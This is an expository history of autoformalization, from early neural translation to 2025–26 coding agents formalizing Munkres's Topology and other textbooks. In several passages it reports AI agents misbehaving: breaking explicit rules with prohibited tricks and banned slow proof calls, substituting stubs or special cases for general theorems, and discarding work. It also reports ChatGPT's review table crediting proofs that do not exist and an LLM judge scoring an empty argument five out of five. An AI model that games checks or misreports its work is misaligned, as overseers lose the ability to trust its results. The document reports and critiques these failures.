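Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, shared Urban's interest in a loop between translation and proof. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) named two obstacles that Urban's group also faced: the shortage of aligned pairs and the risk of training on mistranslations.

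In a forum thread opened by Salvi (2024), *Autoformalisation*, Jason Rute recalled a 2020 talk in which Szegedy described the "brick walls" his team was hitting. Rute added that "everything changed in 2022".

The change came from *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy. They used two existing large language models, Codex and PaLM, rather than training a translator. Both models had already learned to predict the next word from huge amounts of text and code. The prompt contained a few examples of English problems with their Isabelle versions, followed by a new problem. As Rute (2022) put it when the paper came out, "one basically has to ask the model in the right way".

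In one problem, girls line up at school in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. PaLM correctly translated this into the statement that if n mod 8 = 7, then n mod 4 = 3. Wu and colleagues checked Codex's translations of 150 competition problems by hand and judged 38 (25.3%) to be perfect. Many of the failures came from getting Isabelle's names for concepts wrong. For a linear function, for example, Codex wrote `linear f`, but Isabelle had no ready-made definition of that name with the right meaning.

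Codex's 25.3% and the 65.73% from 2018 measure different things. Codex translated problems that people had written, and people judged the results by meaning. Its task was also easier in one way, because competition problems mostly use concepts that Isabelle's libraries already define.

Wu and colleagues wrote that the earlier supervised results were interesting but "relied on synthetic (natural-looking) data". This is true, and Urban's group had already said so. The 2018 paper called its own dataset synthetic, and the 2020 paper called such data "only a temporary workaround" and warned that its artificial sentences and small vocabulary would make a model generalize less well. The 2020 paper oversells its work only in its abstract, which defines informal mathematics as "human-written mathematical sentences in the LaTeX format". That definition fits ProofWiki, where the models failed, but not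 the dataset that produced the good results.

The objection therefore applies to reading 65.73% as a success rate on real mathematics, which the group never claimed it was, but not to making pairs by working backwards from formal text. According to Rute's 2024 summary, later researchers used this method again to train language models, but could now have a language model write the informal half. Pretraining had mainly removed the need to start with a large aligned corpus. In July 2022, weeks after Wu and colleagues' paper appeared, Urban still listed data as "our biggest bottleneck" and asked his audience to help.

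### Urban steps back, and a dispute over credit

The 2018 results made Urban more optimistic. He recalls that the attention-based models were surprisingly good and that he "started to believe my own autoformalization propaganda", meaning that he expected the technology to be usable in well under the 25 years he had forecast. But from 2020 on, industrial teams with far more resources entered the field. With some exceptions, he turned to less resource-intensive projects in theorem proving and the automatic invention of conjectures, where he could still build loops between learning and reasoning.

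He also thought some of the newcomers' enthusiasm was "perhaps too heavy", and complained in a footnote about claims of "introducing autoformalization". The footnote doesn't name anyone. It would be an unfair description of Wu and colleagues' paper, since they cite Wang and colleagues in the sentence that defines the task and discuss the Wang team's experiments under related work. In the published version of his essay, Szegedy thanked Urban and Kaliszyk for "their pioneering work" and for sharing their vision and expertise.

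Urban's group wrote in its 2020 paper, "We coin this research effort as autoformalization", although the group had used the word in 2018 and Szegedy had put it in a title in 2019. Urban now traces the word to his 2014 talk. The idea is much older, and the group's 2020 paper notes a hint of it in a 1954 article by the logician Hao Wang. Urban's group has a stronger claim to being the first to learn the translation from aligned examples and the first to use neural networks for it.

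## Language-model agents formalize a topology textbook

Urban came back to autoformalization in late 2025. Since ChatGPT appeared, he had occasionally tried using it to formalize a four-page paper about Ramsey numbers, but it wasn't very good at long pieces of work. Then Zar Goertzel, a former co-author, reported good progress with coding agents, and by the end of the year Urban had used one to formalize the whole paper in about 13,000 lines of Lean. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs, and the output of those programs helps determine what it does next.

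On November 21, Urban started an agent formalizing James Munkres's *Topology*, a standard textbook. The part on general topology is 241 pages long and has 39 sections.

### One prompt, repeated

The agent wrote its formalization in Megalodon, a proof assistant that Chad Brown developed and few people use. Megalodon's small library covers set theory and the real numbers. To keep the file short, Urban and Brown replaced most of the library's proofs with `admit`, a placeholder that Megalodon accepts provisionally. Urban told the agent to trust the theorems whose proofs had been replaced.

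By December 22, Urban had settled on ChatGPT 5.2, which he ran through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The work went in a loop:

1. The agent reads a file of standing instructions, then adds definitions, theorems and proofs.
2. It runs Megalodon, which prints a message if it finds an error and prints nothing if everything is correct.
3. The agent repairs the errors, saves a numbered backup and carries on.
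4. Once a minute, a script checks whether the text on the agent's screen has changed. If it hasn't, the script types in a fixed prompt, which tells the agent to read the instructions again and "work as long as possible".

Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. The loop is simpler than the one he planned in 2014 because the model never trains on the proofs that pass the checker, and only the formalization and the instructions change.

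By January, Urban was on the 14th version of the instructions, and many of the rules came from earlier mistakes. One makes the agent compare the length of each backup with the previous one, because it had once thrown away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. Another tells it to stop jumping around in search of easy lemmas. Early on, the agent sometimes wrote a stub or a special case where the book had a general theorem. Urban thought this was dangerous, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and might later mistake the simplified version for the real one.

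Urban occasionally overrode the routine. On New Year's Eve he told the agent to work only on Urysohn's lemma, a well-known theorem, until it had a complete proof. The agent began trying tricks that the instructions prohibited, and he had to remind it that the usual rules still applied. It finished the 2,964-line proof the same day.

By January 4 the agent had written 160,000 lines, with more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems. It had written about 130,000 of those lines in the two weeks since December 22. The formalization was still incomplete, and some theorems relied on placeholder proofs.

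Those two weeks cost Urban about $100, half of a $200 monthly subscription. He also used a tool to calculate what the same usage would cost at the per-call prices companies pay. Over 47 hours, the total rose from $1,918 to $2,534, or about $13 an hour. Two weeks at that rate would cost roughly $4,400. Urban wondered whether the AI companies were selling subscriptions cheaply to win customers or overcharging their business users. An individual could pay $100 for this usage in early 2026, but the computing may have cost far more.

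### The battle of the Tietze Hill

The longest proof was of the Tietze extension theorem. By this theorem, if a space X is normal, any continuous function on a closed subset of X with values between −1 and 1 extends to a continuous function on all of X. A space is normal if any two closed sets with no common points lie inside two open sets with no common points.

The textbook proof builds the extension as a sum of continuous functions on X. The first, g₁, differs from f by at most 2/3 on A. Adding the second, g₂, reduces the error to at most 4/9. After n functions the error is at most (2/3)ⁿ, so the infinite sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … equals f on A.

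Finishing the proof requires showing that this infinite sum is continuous, which takes some theory about limits of functions. The agent's version of that theory relied on complete metric spaces, which Munkres defines only in section 43, after proving Tietze's theorem in section 35.

The agent had the first correction and needed a general argument for all of them. Instead, it wrote out the second in full, then the third, and so on. It tried to move the material on limits earlier in the file, but Megalodon rejected the change because that material used a definition that came later. The agent undid the move and continued to the twelfth correction. Twelve corrections still leave an error of up to (2/3)¹², or about 0.008, and no finite number would have been enough. The proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours.

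Megalodon reported no errors in any of this because every line was valid, and it does not check whether a step is useful.

Shortly afterwards, the agent succeeded in moving the material on limits, using placeholders for the facts it still lacked, and then proved those facts. Urban had told it to work on nothing else, and it finished on the evening of January 4, after about 20 hours. The proof has 10,369 lines, of which Urban considers about 6,000 useless. He also blames the book, because such a gap can seriously hinder people who formalize it.

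### Finitely many, or two?

Megalodon cannot check whether a formal theorem matches what Munkres meant. Urban had ChatGPT pick 30 major results and assess them, and he warned that its table "may be incorrect in various ways". One of the 30 is Munkres's Theorem 26.7, that the product of finitely many compact spaces is compact. (A space is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets already do.) ChatGPT's comment was "Nontrivial induction; proof infrastructure appears solid." But the formal statement that Urban prints in the appendix is only that if two spaces X and Y are compact, then so is X × Y. The number of spaces is fixed at two, so the theorem doesn't contain the induction that ChatGPT praised. The theorem's name in the file is `finite_product_compact`, which may explain the mistake.

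A mathematician could easily supply the missing step by treating X × Y × Z as the product of X × Y and Z. But someone who trusted the table would think that the agent had already proved the general theorem. The table has the same error for products of connected spaces. ChatGPT found a "correct induction on finite products", but the printed statement again covers only products of two spaces.

### The same book in Isabelle

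Urban repeated the experiment in March 2026 with Dustin Bryant, Jonathan Julián Huerta y Munive and Kaliszyk. They used Isabelle, which has a large library and a strong hammer called Sledgehammer. Megalodon's hammer doesn't select relevant facts from the library or turn the provers' results into Megalodon proofs, and Urban had found it of little use.

Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) report in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions, the theorem statements and many of the proofs between March 2 and 13. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took over on March 21 and filled the remaining gaps by April 3. The formalization took 24 active days and has 85,472 lines of code, none written by a person. It contains 806 lemmas, theorems and corollaries, with no placeholder proofs.

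At first, the models tended to close each step with one of Isabelle's general-purpose proof commands, such as `auto`. With thousands of simplification rules loaded from the library, a single command could search for minutes without success. Eventually the team banned such commands from new code and imposed this procedure:

1. The agent writes an outline of the proof as a chain of intermediate claims, each with the placeholder `sorry` for a proof.
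2. Isabelle checks that the outline is well formed.
3. Sledgehammer spends up to ten seconds on each claim, in a single run over the whole file.
4. The agent replaces each placeholder with the fastest proof that Sledgehammer found.
5. If Sledgehammer found none, the agent splits the claim into smaller ones and tries again.

The language model plans the proof and the provers fill in the steps. Proofs written this way consist of many short lemmas, so there are two ways to compare their length with Megalodon's:

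| Theorem | Megalodon, main proof | Isabelle, main proof | Isabelle, whole section of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn's lemma | 2,964 lines | 287 lines | 3,126 lines |
| Urysohn's metrization theorem | 2,174 lines | 1,196 lines | 3,373 lines |
| Tietze extension theorem | 10,369 lines | 324 lines | 3,597 lines |

ChatGPT 5.2 proved all three theorems in both systems, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. For Tietze's theorem, Isabelle's library already had much of the analysis that the Megalodon agent had to build. It's less clear why the Isabelle version has no gaps. Bryant and colleagues mostly credit Sledgehammer, but they also switched to a newer model for the second phase and left out the book's exercises, which the Megalodon agent had included.

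The agent still needed supervision. In the second phase, the script sent 635 of the 764 messages and a person typed the other 129, including 59 corrections. One correction was "how did you again manage to smuggle in uncontrolled slow by calls???" The second phase would have cost $8,895 at list prices, but the team paid about $160 through a subscription.

### What the human reviewers found

Bryant and colleagues reviewed the March 31 version of the formalization, reading about 53,000 lines in detail and sampling the rest. The most serious problem they found was in the definition of a topology, the concept on which the whole book depends.

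A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called the open sets. It must contain the empty set and X itself, along with all unions and finite intersections of its members. The agent's definition left out the requirement that the open sets be subsets of X. Under that definition, the collection of ∅, {0}, {1} and {0, 1} counts as a topology on {0}, which makes {1} an open set in a space that doesn't contain 1.

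Bryant and colleagues maintain that "no proved theorem is wrong", because each theorem states the missing conditions as explicit assumptions. This explanation doesn't quite work here, because the assumption is that T is a topology on X, and the formalization's definition of a topology is itself too loose. Theorems that only assume that something is a topology have a better defence, because a theorem that holds for everything the loose definition accepts also holds for every genuine topology. But a theorem that concludes that something is a topology proves less than it should.

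Theorem 15.1 has this problem and another one. Munkres shows how to build a basis for the product of two spaces, which is a small collection of open sets that generates all the others. The Isabelle version proves only that the product topology is a topology. The reviewers found several more discrepancies:

- Theorem 26.7, on products of compact spaces, again covers only two spaces.
- Theorem 19.1 omits the condition that distinguishes the product topology from another one, the box topology.
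- Lemma 23.1 has Munkres's number but only restates the definition of connectedness.
- Theorem 28.2, on sequential compactness, is missing.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the team's claim that all 156 numbered results in the book have formal counterparts, unless the agent added the theorem in the final three days. The reviewers judged the formalization "correct but rough" and thought an expert could clean it up in days rather than weeks.

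### A checked book is not a library

Chow (2026), in *Autoformalization using Megalodon*, asked users of Lean what they could learn from Urban's first experiment. Several were impressed, but Lua Viana Reis replied that people use a well-designed library for much more than checking statements. Reis said that formalizing an introductory book was "quite far from engineering a library like Mathlib", Lean's main library, which has about two million lines. Auguste Poiroux agreed, arguing that if the two tasks were equivalent, ten people could produce a library of that size in a month by copying Urban's method.

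The Isabelle formalization is an example of what Reis meant. The agent wrote its own definition of a topological space, which is incompatible with the one in Isabelle's library, so nobody can easily combine theorems from the two. It also defined "countable" twice, although the library already had a definition. By contrast, Lawrence Paulson used Claude to prove Urysohn's metrization theorem on top of the existing library, in 275 lines and about two and a half hours.

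The objection is a reason to doubt that each formalized text will make the next one easier, because that only happens if later texts can use the earlier definitions. It doesn't affect Urban's result, since he had set out to formalize a book.

Some Lean users wanted the rough code anyway. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) wrote that most maintainers were "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write Mathlib, and asked what was wrong with it. He needed many facts about elliptic curves for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and was prepared to accept proofs ten times longer than necessary. Two newer projects use AI to review formalizations. Lean Pool collects formalizations that don't fit Mathlib's scope and replaces human reviewers with automatic style checks and language models. The maintainers of Tau Ceti, another Lean library, have AI reviewers look for mistranslated statements and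 for theorems that are true only because they have no content.

### The forecast for 2026

Urban ended his January paper by saying it was "quite possible" that most reasonably written mathematics textbooks and papers would have formal versions by the end of 2026. He added "or perhaps not", noting that the method might run into limits. He kept both sentences in the version for that year's Interactive Theorem Proving conference. Bryant and colleagues wrote that their complete formalization supported the forecast.

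Munkres was a favourable test case, though. Mathlib already contains all three theorems in the table above, and the Isabelle, Mizar and HOL Light libraries also cover a good deal of topology. The models' training data may have included formal proofs of the same results, even if it contained very little Megalodon.

A team at Meta used about 30,000 agents to formalize a graduate textbook on a harder subject, algebraic combinatorics, most of which was not in Mathlib (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). The book has more than 500 pages, and the team set 340 of its definitions and theorems as targets. The agents formalized all of them in one week, writing 130,000 lines of code at an estimated cost of $100,000.

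The agents also wrote two formal versions of the Bender–Knuth involution, an operation the book takes five pages to define, and each was wrong in a different way. They proved lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong version and recorded counterexamples to those that were false, but they didn't trace the problem back to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues had to interrupt the run a few times and order a deeper analysis of what was blocking progress.

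They estimate that modern research rests on between 1,000 and 10,000 textbooks. In May 2026 the same group released Atlas, a Lean library that *AutoformBot* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes. Atlas covers 26 textbooks in 500,000 lines. That is a lot of work for a few months, but 26 textbooks are under 3% of even the lower estimate. Other projects in 2026 worked on probability theory (*From Lecture Notes to Lean*, 2026) and numerical analysis (*Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, 2026). As of early December, formalization is still far from reaching Urban's "most".

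It is also unclear how much of Atlas is faithful. Its average of 19,000 lines per book is far below the 130,000 for the combinatorics text, which could mean thinner coverage, shorter books or more reuse of Mathlib. In the slides *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), the Meta group acknowledges that language models still judge whether the statements are faithful. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that within hours of the release, experts found trivial definitions and theorems that assumed what they were supposed to prove. The language-model judge had given one empty argument five out of five.

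Success rates also depend heavily on the test. On a logic textbook, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a best pass rate of 20.3%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7. That result dates from June, and newer models soon formalized much harder mathematics. In May, a team of people and agents began work on a formal proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a major research result in geometry. One researcher directing a group of Claude agents formalized the rest in 12 days in late August and early September. Asher and colleagues report an output of up to 25,000 new lines a day.

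Provable but wrong statements were a problem there too. One proposition's formal version contained a condition that could never hold, so an agent could prove it without establishing anything, much as misplaced brackets had made Flyspeck formulas provable in 2015. Earlier reviews had missed the error, and a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, found it. People had caught several other errors in the project's statements, and Asher and colleagues still want people to review the definitions and main theorems. For *AutoformBench*, a set of 341 tasks from advanced mathematics, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) likewise had mathematicians write and check every target statement and left the proofs to the agents.

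Reading every line is no longer practical. Asher and colleagues calculate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months for the Kakeya proof alone.
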